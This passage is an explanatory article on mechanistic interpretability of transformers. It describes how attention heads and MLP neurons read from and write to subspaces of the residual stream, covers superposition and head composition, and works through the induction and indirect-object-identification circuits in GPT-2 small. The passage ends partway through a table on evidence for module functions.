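# Transformer circuits as modules that read from and write to feature subspaces

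## What does it mean for part of a transformer to read from and write to a subspace?

A transformer is a neural network that takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In a language model, it predicts the next token. Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to work out, from the network's weights and internal values, which steps lead from the input to the prediction. In their work, a circuit is a set of components, and the connections between them, that together produce a particular behaviour, such as repeating a name from earlier in the text.

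*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives an influential account of how the result of one component in a circuit reaches another, developed on transformers of at most two layers. In this account, every component projects some information out of a vector that all components share, computes something from it, and adds the result back to the same vector. The projection is called "reading" and the addition "writing". Both use matrix multiplication, and the matrices determine which directions of the shared vector a component can respond to and which directions its output can lie along.

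### The residual stream

A transformer first turns each token into a vector of fixed length $d$, called the token's embedding. In GPT-2 small, the smallest version of OpenAI's 2019 model, $d$ is 768. The vector then passes through a stack of blocks, 12 of them in GPT-2 small. Each block contains an attention layer, which moves information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer, which processes each position separately. Each layer computes an update and adds it to the vector it receives. After the last block, an unembedding matrix converts the vector into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary.

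The running vector at a token position is the residual stream. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, writes it as

$$x_i = \mathrm{emb}(t_i) + \mathrm{pos}(i) + \sum_{c} \Delta_c(i),$$

where $t_i$ is the token at position $i$, $\mathrm{pos}(i)$ is a vector that encodes the position (GPT-2 adds one at the start, while many later models handle position differently), and $\Delta_c(i)$ is the output of component $c$, with the sum running over all components in earlier layers. The equation involves no approximation. At any depth one can take the 768 numbers apart into a list of contributions and name the component that made each.

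Elhage and colleagues describe the stream as a communication channel, because it does no processing of its own. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states the same point as a formal proposition and adds that there is no other channel. An MLP layer has access only to the stream at its own position, and an attention layer obtains information about earlier tokens only from the streams at those tokens. Whatever one module contributes to a later one therefore has to pass through a residual stream somewhere. (A module here is any part of the model that one chooses to treat as a unit: an attention head, a single neuron, a whole layer.)

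### What an attention head can read and write

An attention layer consists of several heads that run in parallel (12 in GPT-2 small). Each head works internally with much shorter vectors, of length 64. Its matrices $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ each have 64 rows and 768 columns and take the stream as input. A fourth matrix, $W_O$, has 768 rows and 64 columns and produces the output. Leaving out bias terms, the head computes its update at position $i$ as follows.

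1. It forms a query $W_Q x_i$ at position $i$ and a key $W_K x_j$ at every position $j$ up to and including $i$.
2. It takes the dot product of the query with each key, divides by $\sqrt{64}$, and applies the softmax function, which turns the scores into positive weights $A_{ij}$ that sum to one.
3. It forms a value $W_V x_j$ at each position and averages the values with those weights.
4. It multiplies the average by $W_O$ and adds the result to the stream at position $i$.

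Textbooks usually describe the last step as stacking the results of all heads into one long vector and multiplying it by one large output matrix. Splitting that matrix into one block per head gives the same numbers and makes it clear that each head adds its own term to the stream.

Multiplying $x_j$ by $W_V$ gives 64 numbers, each the dot product of $x_j$ with one row of the matrix. Any part of $x_j$ that is perpendicular to all 64 rows contributes nothing, so the value depends only on the part that lies in the span of the rows. This span, the row space of $W_V$, is the read subspace. It has at most 64 dimensions, so at least 704 dimensions of the stream have no effect on the value. For any $z$, the product $W_O z$ is a weighted sum of the 64 columns of $W_O$, so the head's output always lies in the span of those columns. This span, the column space of $W_O$, is the write subspace.

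A head thus has three read subspaces, one each for queries, keys and values. These may coincide, overlap partly or share no directions. Together they span at most 192 of the 768 dimensions.

Queries, keys and values are intermediate steps, and one can multiply them away. The attention score between positions $i$ and $j$ is

$$\frac{(W_Q x_i)^\top (W_K x_j)}{\sqrt{64}} = \frac{x_i^\top \left(W_Q^\top W_K\right) x_j}{\sqrt{64}},$$

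and the head's output at position $i$ is

$$\sum_j A_{ij}\, (W_O W_V)\, x_j .$$

The product $W_Q^\top W_K$ is the QK map, which determines the positions that the head attends to. (Wang writes it as $W_Q W_K^\top$, with the matrices transposed.) The product $W_O W_V$ is the OV map, which determines what the head copies from those positions and where in the stream it writes the copy. Each product is a 768 by 768 matrix, but its rank is at most 64 because it maps through a vector of length 64. With the attention weights held fixed, the head's output is a linear function of the streams it attends to, because the head's only non-linearity is the softmax that produces those weights.

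The weight matrices affect the model's behaviour only through their products, such as $W_Q^\top W_K$. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, point out that multiplying $W_Q$ on the left by any invertible 64 by 64 matrix $\Lambda$, and $W_K$ by the inverse transpose of $\Lambda$, doesn't change the attention scores. The third entry of a query vector and the angle between two queries therefore depend on which of these equivalent weights training happened to produce. The read subspace is the same for all of them, because it is the row space of $W_Q$, and multiplying $W_Q$ on the left by an invertible matrix doesn't change its row space.

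A subspace specifies which directions can matter, but not how much. The singular values of the QK map measure how strongly the map amplifies each of its principal directions. *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (2026) defines effective rank as the smallest number of principal directions that account for a chosen share of the total squared singular values. A head with a nominal rank of 64 could have an effective rank of five. When researchers refer to the subspace that a head reads, they often mean the few directions with the largest singular values, and they choose the cut-off.

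### Neurons and MLP layers

An MLP layer in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons, four for every dimension of the stream. Each neuron has a read vector $r_m$ and a write vector $w_m$, both of length 768. The neuron takes the dot product $a_m = r_m^\top x$, applies a fixed non-linear function $g$ to the result, and adds $g(a_m)\, w_m$ to the stream. It therefore reads from one direction and writes along one direction, and $g(a_m)$ determines how much it writes.

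The 3,072 read vectors can span all 768 dimensions of the stream, in which case the layer as a whole responds to every direction in it.

| Part of GPT-2 small | Matrix shape | Dimensions it can read or write |
|---|---|---|
| One head, through $W_Q$, $W_K$ or $W_V$ | 64 × 768 | reads at most 64 |
| One head, through $W_O$ | 768 × 64 | writes to at most 64 |
| One neuron, read vector | 1 × 768 | reads 1 |
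| One neuron, write vector | 768 × 1 | writes to 1 |
| Whole MLP layer, input | 3,072 × 768 | reads up to 768 |
| Whole MLP layer, output | 768 × 3,072 | writes to up to 768 |

Saying that an MLP layer "reads a subspace" is thus usually uninformative, and becomes informative only for smaller units. Attention layers, however, seem to write mostly to a smaller subspace, even though 12 heads with 64 dimensions each could fill all 768. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) measured how many dimensions of a layer's output one must keep to recover over 99% of the predictive performance lost when the output is set to zero. This took 39.1% of the dimensions for attention outputs, 95.3% for MLP outputs and 96.9% for the residual stream. The proposed explanation is that the write subspaces of different heads overlap.

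### Connections through the stream

Because the stream is a sum and each read is linear, the input to a later module splits into one term per earlier module. If an earlier layer adds $W_{\text{out}}\, z$ to the stream and a later layer multiplies the stream by $W_{\text{in}}$, the earlier layer contributes $W_{\text{in}} W_{\text{out}}\, z$ to the later layer's input. Elhage and colleagues call the product $W_{\text{in}} W_{\text{out}}$ the virtual weights, because they behave like direct connections between the two layers. The product does not depend on how many blocks separate the layers.

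For two neurons, the virtual weight is a single number, the dot product of the earlier neuron's write vector with the later neuron's read vector. If it is zero, the earlier neuron has no direct effect on the later one, although it may still affect it indirectly through modules in between. For two heads there are three such products, one for each of the later head's input matrices, and they are the basis of what the literature calls composition. The simplest case involves no layers. Multiplying the unembedding matrix by the embedding matrix gives a token's effect on the prediction when its embedding travels straight down the stream. This path can capture only which token tends to follow which. Virtual weights come from the parameters alone, and as Wang stresses, they show which channels the weights permit. They don't show whether a given text uses those channels.

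The individual coordinates of the stream have no meaning in this scheme. If one rotated every vector in the stream and rotated all the matrices that read from or write to it to match, the model would still make identical predictions, even though the coordinates had changed. Interpretability researchers therefore say that the stream has no privileged basis. The activations inside an MLP layer do have one, because the function $g$ acts on each neuron separately, so rotating its input does not generally rotate its output in the same way. It therefore makes sense to ask what a single neuron responds to, but to interpret the stream, researchers have to find meaningful directions and subspaces rather than examine single coordinates.

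What a module writes stays in the sum unless a later module adds its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that trained models do this. Some MLP neurons have read and write vectors that point in nearly opposite directions, so the neuron detects a component along some direction and subtracts it. Some heads attend mostly to the current token and have OV maps with large negative eigenvalues, which would have a similar effect. They call this memory management but are tentative about it, since the same weights might instead delete information only under certain conditions.

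Such clearing would make sense because the stream is crowded. Elhage and colleagues give the example of layer 25 in a 50-layer model with the usual four neurons per stream dimension. The model has 100 times as many neurons before that point as the stream has dimensions, and 100 times as many after it. All information passing from the earlier neurons to the later ones has to go through the stream.

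### More features than dimensions

In this literature, a feature is a property of the input or of the model's intermediate results that the model represents, such as the text being in French or the current word being plural. Suppose each feature $f$ has its own direction $W_f$, and the stream is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its feature's strength $x_f$. If all the directions had to be perpendicular, a stream of 768 dimensions could hold at most 768 features. In superposition, a model stores more features than it has dimensions by using directions that overlap slightly. This works because the number of almost perpendicular directions that fit in a space grows exponentially with its dimension, and because most features are absent from most texts, so few overlaps matter at any one time.

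Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) demonstrated the effect in *Toy Models of Superposition*, using tiny networks trained on synthetic data to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were present most of the time, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. The authors say it is very unclear how far these findings carry over to real networks.

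Overlap has a price, which a small example makes concrete. Take a stream of four dimensions. Writer A adds 3 along the direction $(1, 0, 0, 0)$, and writer B adds 2 along $(0.6, 0.8, 0, 0)$. The stream then holds

$$(3, 0, 0, 0) + (1.2, 1.6, 0, 0) = (4.2, 1.6, 0, 0).$$

A later module can recover the number that A wrote by taking the dot product of the stream with the read vector $(1, -0.75, 0, 0)$, which gives $4.2 - 0.75 \times 1.6 = 3$. This works for any amounts that A and B write, because the read vector's dot product with A's direction is 1 and with B's direction is $0.6 - 0.75 \times 0.8 = 0$. Reading with A's own direction, $(1,0,0,0)$, would give 4.2, because B's contribution adds 1.2 along that axis.

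The best direction for reading a feature therefore depends on what else is in the stream, and need not be the direction in which the feature was written. If a third writer added 1 along $(0,1,0,0)$, the corrected reader would return 2.25, while the obvious reader would be no less accurate than before. The third and fourth entries of the read vector could take any value as long as no module writes along those axes, so a read vector may have large components that have no effect on its output.

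Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, turn this observation into a theory. They distinguish a feature's representation vector $a_i$, the direction along which it enters the activations, from its probe vector $b_i$, the direction that recovers it. A probe for feature $i$ returns

$$\hat z_i = \sum_j z_j \langle b_i, a_j \rangle ,$$

where $z_j$ is the strength of feature $j$. What recovery requires is that $\langle b_i, a_i \rangle$ be close to 1 and that the products with all other representation vectors be close to 0. It does not require the representation vectors to be nearly perpendicular to one another. Garg and colleagues construct cases in which all the representation vectors point almost the same way, all the probe vectors point almost the same way, and each feature's two vectors are almost perpendicular to each other, and yet every feature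 can be read accurately. Such extremes need long vectors. If representation and probe vectors both have length 1, accurate recovery forces the two to align. In the example above the corrected read vector has length 1.25, and the cosine of its angle with A's direction is $1/1.25 = 0.8$.

They also prove that if at most $k$ of $m$ features are present at once, a number of dimensions proportional to $k^2 \log m$ is enough for linear reading to within a fixed error, and that close to that many are necessary. The total number of features can therefore grow exponentially with the width of the stream, but the number present at once can grow only about as fast as the square root of the width. A non-linear decoder would need only a number of dimensions proportional to $k \log(m/k)$, but modules that read by a matrix multiplication can't decode non-linearly at the moment of reading. For these modules,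 the number of features present at once is a tighter constraint than the total number of features.

Yao and colleagues derive the distinction between read vectors and written directions in another way. If an invertible matrix $M$ changes the stream's coordinates, so that $x$ becomes $Mx$, a written direction $v$ becomes $Mv$, but a read vector $w$ must become $M^{-\top} w$ to keep returning the same number. The two are therefore different kinds of object, even though both are stored as lists of the same length. In the example, one can choose an $M$ that leaves A's direction unchanged and sends B's to $(0,1,0,0)$. The read vector then becomes $(1,0,0,0)$, the same as A's written direction, so the discrepancy disappears in the new coordinates. Claims that two modules "use the same direction" therefore need to specify whether they mean a read or a written direction, and in which coordinates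 the modules are compared.

### Normalisation and rotary position encoding

Normalisation is the more widespread of two features of real transformers that complicate the algebra. Before each read, the model takes a copy of the stream, subtracts the average of its entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies learned scale factors and offsets. The stream itself doesn't change, so the sum remains exact. Elhage and colleagues show in their 2021 paper that the neighbouring weight matrices can absorb everything except the division, since subtracting the average is a linear operation that removes a single direction. The divisor depends on the entire vector, including the parts outside a module's read subspace.

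Suppose the four-dimensional model above divides the stream vector by the root mean square of its entries, a common simplified form of normalisation. The corrected reader then returns 1.33 instead of 3. If another writer adds 6 along the third axis, which the reader does not read, the reading falls to 0.80. A write outside a module's read subspace can thus change the overall scale of what the module receives, but not the proportions among the things it reads. Normalisation also limits how the stream can be re-described without changing the model's behaviour. Rotations are still allowed because they preserve the length of a vector, but the matrix $M$ from the previous example does not preserve length and would change a normalised model's predictions.

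Rotary position encoding affects only the QK map. Models that use it, such as the Pythia family but not GPT-2, rotate each query and key by an amount that depends on the token's position before taking their dot product. The attention score becomes $x_i^\top W_Q^\top R_{j-i} W_K x_j / \sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$, where $d_{\text{head}}$ is the length of the head's queries and keys and $R_{j-i}$ is a rotation that depends on the distance between the two tokens, so each distance has its own QK map. The read subspaces of queries and keys stay the same because a rotation inside the head is invertible, but the query direction that matches a given key direction depends on the distance between the tokens.

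### Which parts are algebra and which are hypotheses

Much of this account is true of a standard transformer by construction, once normalisation and rotary encoding are allowed for. The stream is a sum, modules read from it and write to it by linear projection, each matrix of a head in GPT-2 small can read from or write to at most 64 dimensions, and virtual weights give the direct effect of one module on the input of another. No experiment could overturn these statements for such a model, but they depend on the architecture. *Objective-Specialized Residual Streams in Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026) studies models with two or four parallel residual streams, a learned matrix that mixes them, and gates that set how much each layer reads from and writes to each stream. In these models, a later layer receives an earlier write only after the mixing, so the product that defines the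 virtual weights would have to include the mixing matrices.

The linear representation hypothesis is the empirical claim that features correspond to directions. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) separates a strong version, on which all features are directions, from a weak one, on which some are. The weak version is nearly impossible to refute, because its defenders can always reply that a counterexample is not one of the features it covers. The strong version has counterexamples. In GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, for instance, the days of the week lie on a circle. Since a circle fits in a plane, this finding is compatible with the looser idea that a feature occupies a small subspace, which is all that reading from and writing to subspaces requires.

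Lee and colleagues propose that a claim of this kind should name the model, the place in the model, the feature and the data. An experiment on a small transformer trained on moves in the board game Othello illustrates why. The researchers used linear probes, which are read vectors fitted to recover a chosen property. Probes for whether a piece was black or white reached only 62 to 75% accuracy, while probes for whether it belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent reached 99%. The model did represent the board linearly, but in terms of whose turn it was rather than color. A successful probe shows only that a module could read along that direction, not that any module in the network does.

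A further hypothesis is that modules specialise, each reading a few features and writing a few others in a way that a person can describe. The algebra doesn't imply this, because a head could use its 64 dimensions for several purposes. *Talking Heads* (2024) found signals between attention heads confined to one or two dimensions when the later head used them in its queries or values, but did not find the same for keys. We would expect such narrow channels if modules specialise. But the write subspaces of heads overlap, so a module tuned to read one head's output will often pick up some of another's, which is harder to reconcile with any simple version of the hypothesis.

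## How do reads and writes join into a circuit?

Whatever a module writes can reach every later module through the stream, so a transformer has many possible connections. GPT-2 small has 32,491, counting the token embedding as a sender, the final logits as a receiver, and each head's queries, keys and values as three separate receivers. To describe a circuit, researchers pick out the small share of these connections that matters for one behaviour, and they do this at two levels of detail.

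### Two definitions

The common definition of a circuit treats the model as a graph whose nodes are modules, with an edge from one module to another wherever the output of the first can contribute to the input of the second. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes a circuit as a sparse subgraph responsible for a given behaviour. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes interventions part of the definition. To give "responsible for" a fixed meaning, anyone who proposes a circuit should state how some measure, such as the difference between two logits, changes when one removes a node or replaces its output with a baseline value or with its output from another run.

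Researchers disagree about what should count as a node. According to *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026), Olah and colleagues defined circuits in 2020 as features and the weighted connections between them. Work on transformers mostly uses attention heads and MLP layers as nodes instead. These are easier to list because the architecture fixes them, whereas a feature is a hypothesis about what the model represents.

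A subgraph doesn't specify what its nodes do. In *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation*, Lan, Torr and Barez (2023) find the subgraph and interpret its nodes in separate stages. They prompted GPT-2 small with text such as "Bob was born in March. Grant was born in April. Madison was born in", along with versions that used numerals and number words. To find the graph, they ablated one module at a time and kept it only if performance fell below 80% of the full model's. They then used attention patterns and module outputs to assign roles, which could be wrong even if the graph is right. Head 4.4 (layer 4, head 4, counting from zero) seems to link adjacent members of a sequence, head 9.1 attends to the latest member, and MLP layer 9 seems to do most of the computation of the next one.

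In the finer definition, each node has a read subspace, a function and a write subspace, and each edge is a channel, a low-dimensional subspace through which one module's output reaches another's input. *Talking Heads* describes a similar structure, in which heads write features into low-rank subspaces that later layers read. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) separates nodes from edges in the same way. Its virtual weights cover the path through the residual stream from a write to a read, while non-linear steps such as the softmax are part of the nodes.

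This definition is stricter, so a proposed circuit can be wrong in more ways. An edge in a subgraph records only that one module's output matters to another, while a channel also specifies which part of the output matters. Replacing the rest should then leave the reading module's input unchanged, except for rescaling by normalisation. Stating a module's function also entails predictions about untested inputs.

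### Three ways for one head to use another's output

A later head can pick up an earlier head's output in its keys, its queries or its values. Take a writer $w$ in an earlier layer and a reader $r$ in a later one, and leave out normalisation. If $A^w_{jm}$ is the weight with which the writer at position $j$ attends to position $m$, the writer adds $\sum_m A^w_{jm} W_{OV,w}\, x_m$ to the stream at position $j$, where $x_m$ is the stream that it received at position $m$. The reader's attention score between positions $i$ and $j$ then contains the term

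$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{64}} \sum_m A^w_{jm}\; x_i^\top \left(W_{QK,r}\, W_{OV,w}\right) x_m .$$

The reader thus compares what is at position $i$ with something that the writer moved from $m$ to $j$, which is called key composition. Making the same substitution on the query side, or in the reader's output, gives the other two products.

| Kind | Matrix product | Where the writer has to write | What it changes in the reader |
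|---|---|---|---|
| Key composition | $W_{QK,r}\, W_{OV,w}$ | the position that the reader may attend to | which positions match a given query |
| Query composition | $W_{QK,r}^\top\, W_{OV,w}$ | the reader's own position | what the reader's query matches |
| Value composition | $W_{OV,r}\, W_{OV,w}$ | the position that the reader attends to | what the reader copies |

Each product contains the virtual weights between the two heads. If a product is zero, the writing head has no direct effect on the reading head by that route.

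Under value composition, the two heads behave like a single one, which Elhage and colleagues call a virtual attention head. Its OV map is $W_{OV,r} W_{OV,w}$ and its attention pattern is the matrix product $A^r A^w$. If the reader attends from $i$ to $j$ with weight 0.8, and the writer attends from $j$ to $m$ with weight 0.9, the pair moves information from $m$ to $i$ through $j$ with weight 0.72. Key and query composition don't reduce to a single head in this way, because they act through the softmax.

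### From a product of layers to a sum of paths

Elhage and colleagues worked out the total effect of these combinations in models with attention layers but no MLP layers. Their models feed position information only into queries and keys, which keeps it out of the residual stream. Without normalisation or biases, and with the attention weights held fixed, every layer is linear, so one can multiply the layers out.

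Let $t_j$ be a vector with a 1 in the entry for the token at position $j$ and zeros elsewhere, $W_E$ the embedding matrix and $W_U$ the unembedding matrix. A one-layer model's logits at position $i$ are

$$W_U W_E\, t_i \;+\; \sum_h \sum_j A^h_{ij}\; W_U W_{OV,h} W_E\, t_j .$$

Each term is a path from a token to the logits. The direct path stays in the residual stream, and every other path passes through one head. A head can raise the probability of a next token given the current token and one earlier token, but it can't adjust each combination of the three independently. If a head attends to "keep" from both "in" and "at", and its OV map turns "keep" into higher logits for both "mind" and "bay", it promotes "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". It also promotes "keep … in bay", because the OV map receives only the earlier token. Elhage and colleagues found many such errors in their one-layer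 models.

A two-layer model adds the paths that pass through a head in each layer:

$$\sum_{h_2} \sum_{h_1} \sum_j \left(A^{h_2} A^{h_1}\right)_{ij}\; W_U W_{OV,h_2} W_{OV,h_1} W_E\, t_j .$$

With 12 heads in each layer, the logits are the sum of 169 terms: one direct path, 24 single-head paths and 144 virtual heads. In the second layer, the query and the key each depend on the embedding and the 12 first-layer head outputs, so each attention score also has $13 \times 13 = 169$ terms. One uses only embeddings, 12 use key composition alone, 12 use query composition alone and 144 use both.

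The expansion is exact, but finding which terms matter takes an experiment. Elhage and colleagues measured the terms' contributions to the logits of one two-layer model by running it several times. They saved the attention patterns from an ordinary run and reused them in all later runs. In the second run, they stored each head's output but did not add it to the stream, so only the direct path remained. In the third, they added the stored outputs, which restored the paths through one head, and so on. The drop in loss from one run to the next measures the contribution of paths of a given length. The single-head paths through the second layer mattered most, and the virtual heads contributed little. Because every later run reused the same attention patterns, the experiment did not measure the effect of composition on the attention scores, where it turned out to be essential.

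### The induction circuit

In a prompt of the form "A B … A", where the letters stand for arbitrary tokens, the next token is B if the text repeats itself. An induction circuit predicts B using two heads in different layers.

1. At the position of B, a previous-token head in the earlier layer attends one position back, to A. Its value matrix reads A's embedding there, and it writes a transformed copy of it into the stream at B's position, along directions separate from those that hold B's own identity.
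2. At the second A, the induction head in the later layer forms its query from the embedding of A.
3. At every earlier position, the induction head's key matrix reads from the subspace that the previous-token head writes to. At B's position it finds A there, so the key matches the query and the head attends to B. This is key composition.
4. The induction head's value matrix reads B's own identity at that position, and the head writes to the stream at the second A along directions that the unembedding turns into a higher logit for B.

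A nine-dimensional stream is enough to build such a circuit by hand. The first three entries mark the current token as A, B or C, the next three mark the previous token, and the last three are the logits. For the prompt "A B C A", preceded by an all-zero start token, the previous-token head copies the first three entries of each position into the middle three entries of the next. The stream at B is then $(0,1,0 \mid 1,0,0 \mid 0,0,0)$, and at the final A it is $(1,0,0 \mid 0,0,1 \mid 0,0,0)$. The induction head's query reads the first three entries at the final A, which are $(1,0,0)$, and its keys read the middle three at each position. Only the key at B matches. If a match scores 5 and anything else scores 0, the softmax gives B's position a weight of $e^5/(e^5+4) \approx 0.97$. The value matrix then reads the first three entries at that position, and the head writes 0.97 into the logit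 for B.

If we change only the value matrix so that it reads the middle three entries instead, the two heads still attend to the same places, but the model predicts A. A graph with one edge from the previous-token head to the induction head would be identical in both cases, so the finer definition needs to specify the subspaces.

### Finding induction heads in trained models

Elhage and colleagues discovered the circuit in a two-layer attention-only model. To measure how strongly each pair of heads composes, they divided the size of the matrix product by the sizes of the two matrices, then subtracted the value expected for random matrices. A matrix's size here is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. In their original analysis, only key composition stood out, between one first-layer head and several second-layer heads. The first-layer head attended mainly to the previous token.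 The second-layer heads attended to tokens that had followed earlier copies of the current token, both in a paragraph of *Harry Potter* and in a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. The result on random tokens is good evidence that the heads follow a general rule, because statistics about which word follows which are useless there.

They also checked the mechanism in the weights. If the account is right, the matrix $W_E^\top W_{QK,r} W_{OV,w} W_E$, which compares the current token with the token before the attended one, should give high scores when the two are the same. The matrix $W_U W_{OV,r} W_E$ should raise the logit of whatever token the head attends to. Both matrices have a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary, which is too many to inspect entry by entry, so they looked at eigenvalues. A matrix that maps tokens to themselves tends to have positive eigenvalues,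 and in all the induction heads both matrices had mostly positive ones. They had chosen the heads for strong composition, which did not guarantee this result. The result is not proof, because a matrix with only positive eigenvalues can still lower some tokens' own logits.

A later correction reported that the software had a bug that made it respond to the kind of composition found in induction heads and filter out other kinds. In the corrected analysis, the link from the previous-token head remains, but two of the induction heads also read from a head that attends to the last several tokens, so even in this small model the circuit includes more than the minimal two heads.

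Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, looked for induction heads in 34 models, the largest with 40 layers and 13 billion parameters. Analysing weights is much harder when MLP layers are present, so they defined these heads by their behaviour on repeated random tokens. An induction head has to attend to the token that followed an earlier copy of the current one and raise the attended token's logit. These heads appeared in every model with more than one layer, within a narrow window early in training. In the same window, the models became much better at using context. The gap in loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a text grew from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (a unit of prediction loss).

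The timing is only a correlation, but Olsson and colleagues tested the role of composition more directly by changing the architecture. In the account above, a second layer is necessary only because the key at B's position must contain information about A. They therefore trained models in which each head replaces its key $k_j$ with the mixture $\sigma(\alpha)\, k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\, k_{j-1}$, where $\alpha$ is learned and the function $\sigma$ keeps the weight between 0 and 1. One-layer models with this change showed the sudden improvement that ordinary one-layer models never show, and two-layer models showed it earlier than usual.

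When they removed induction heads from small attention-only models, almost all of the improvement from context disappeared. They had no such ablations for their full-scale models, so the claim that induction heads cause most of the improvement there rests on correlation and on the similarity between small and large models. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports ablations on a task with synthetic token sequences. Zeroing all induction heads reduced the performance of models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance, while a model with 3 billion did much worse but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect in any of the models. Induction heads are clearly important for that task, but these ablations do not establish how the heads find the right token.

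Induction heads can find B, the token that followed the first A, in more than one way. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of another route in GPT-2, which adds position vectors to the stream. An earlier head attends from the second A to the first and copies the first A's position vector into the stream at the second. The induction head's query reads that vector and shifts it forward by one position to match the position of B. This route uses query composition instead of key composition, and its earlier head writes at a different place, but both routes produce a head that meets the behavioural definition.

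### The circuit for indirect objects in GPT-2 small

Induction circuits are small enough to check almost completely. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studies a longer chain of heads, which performs indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should predict "Mary". GPT-2 small gives the correct name a higher logit than the repeated name in 99.3% of such sentences, and the average difference is 3.56. The task can be solved by finding the names, discarding the one that occurs twice and outputting the other.

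Wang and colleagues traced the circuit backwards from the logits. They replaced a head's output with its output on a similar sentence containing three unrelated names, but only along the direct paths to a chosen receiver, and looked for cases where Mary's lead over John changed. They then asked which heads affected the ones they had just found. The result has 26 heads in seven classes. (The abstract of the conference version of *Interpretability in the Wild* gives 28.)

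| Class | Heads | Active at | Attend mainly to | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | first "John" | mark "went" as following "John" |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | second "John" | first "John" | location of the first "John" |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | second "John" | "went" | location of the first "John" |
| Inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | final "to" | second "John" | steer attention away from "John" |
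| Name-mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | final "to" | "Mary" | raise the logit of "Mary" |
| Negative name-mover | 10.7, 11.10 | final "to" | "Mary" | lower the logit of "Mary" |
| Backup name-mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | final "to" | varies | take over when name-movers are ablated |

The model's computation starts at the two occurrences of "John". At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend directly to the first and write information about its position. Induction heads at the second "John" do this indirectly. Previous-token heads have already marked "went" as the word after a "John", and the induction heads' keys read that mark, as in the circuit above.

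The inhibition heads act at the final "to", where the model makes its prediction. They attend to the second "John", with an average weight of 0.51, and their value matrices read what the duplicate-token and induction heads wrote there, which is value composition. The inhibition heads write this information into the stream at "to", where the name-movers' queries read it. Through this query composition, the name-movers attend less to "John" and more to "Mary". Their value matrices read "Mary" at its position, and their output raises the logit for "Mary".

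One sentence thus involves all three kinds of composition, as well as induction heads in an unusual role. In a repeated passage, their output would raise the logit of "went", the word that followed "John" last time. Here the inhibition heads use that output as information about location, though Wang and colleagues did not work out how.

### What the inhibition heads pass on

An inhibition head could reduce attention to "John" by writing either the name to avoid or its position. Wang and colleagues call these the token signal and the position signal. To separate them, they ran the model on the original sentence but inserted the inhibition heads' outputs from altered sentences. When they replaced all the names with random ones in the same order, the inserted output carried the right position and an irrelevant name. Exchanging the first two names instead gave the right name and the wrong position.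 Combinations of such changes gave six cases, with the following average differences between the logits of the right and the wrong name.

| Token signal | Original position signal | Inverted position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Inverted | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Inverting only the position signal makes the model favour "John", while inverting only the token signal halves the lead of "Mary". The formula $2.31\,P + 0.99\,T$ fits all six values with an average error of 7% of the original difference. $P$ is 1 if the position signal is original and −1 if it is inverted. $T$ is 1 if the token signal is original, 0 if it is unrelated and −1 if it is inverted. The two signals therefore contribute almost independently, and the position signal has more than twice the effect of the token signal.

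The position signal comes from the duplicate-token and induction heads. Replacing their outputs with ones that carried an altered position lowered the logit difference by at least 88% as much as making the same change at the inhibition heads. Replacing them with outputs for a different name in the same position had less than 8% of that effect. The token signal must therefore take another route, presumably from the embedding of "John", which is also in the residual stream at the position the inhibition heads attend to.

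It is less clear what the position signal encodes. Lengthening the start of the sentence, while keeping the distance between the two occurrences of "John" the same, left the logit difference nearly unchanged (3.57 against 3.56), which rules out dependence on absolute position. Wang and colleagues expected the signal to encode mainly the distance between the two occurrences, but did not confirm this. Either way, the heads pass along a pointer to a name as well as the name itself. *Talking Heads* later found a channel of one or two dimensions in some connections between heads, including the one from inhibition heads to mover heads.

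*S^3martCirc* (2026) sorts these heads into those that pass information on with little change (including the previous-token and inhibition heads) and those that transform it (including the name-movers). The distinction depends on what counts as a change. For example, a name-mover keeps the name's identity, but reads it from the directions that represent input tokens and writes it along directions that the unembedding reads.

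The IOI circuit is a detailed result under the subgraph definition, and on its own it reproduces 87% of the full model's logit difference. It is only partly complete under the finer definition. Wang and colleagues showed what the name-mover heads attend to, and used the OV maps to show that these heads copy names in general. For the duplicate-token heads, they had attention patterns and the effects of interventions, but had not checked whether the QK maps detect matching tokens or whether the OV maps copy position vectors. They also left the MLP layers out of the circuit and let them run as usual. Ablating all the MLPs except the first reduces the logit difference to −1.1, so the 26 heads can't do the task without the later MLPs. Wang and colleagues also could not explain what makes the inhibition heads attend to the second "John" in sentence after sentence.

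## What evidence shows that a module performs a specific computation?

The names "inhibition head" and "name-mover head" describe what certain heads in GPT-2 small supposedly compute. Each name implies that the head is active on the sentences in question, that the model uses the head's output, and that this output depends on the right inputs in the right way. The table lists six possible claims about a module, in rough order of strength.

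| Claim | Tests | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The module is active | Attention pattern, size of the output | Whether any later module uses the output |
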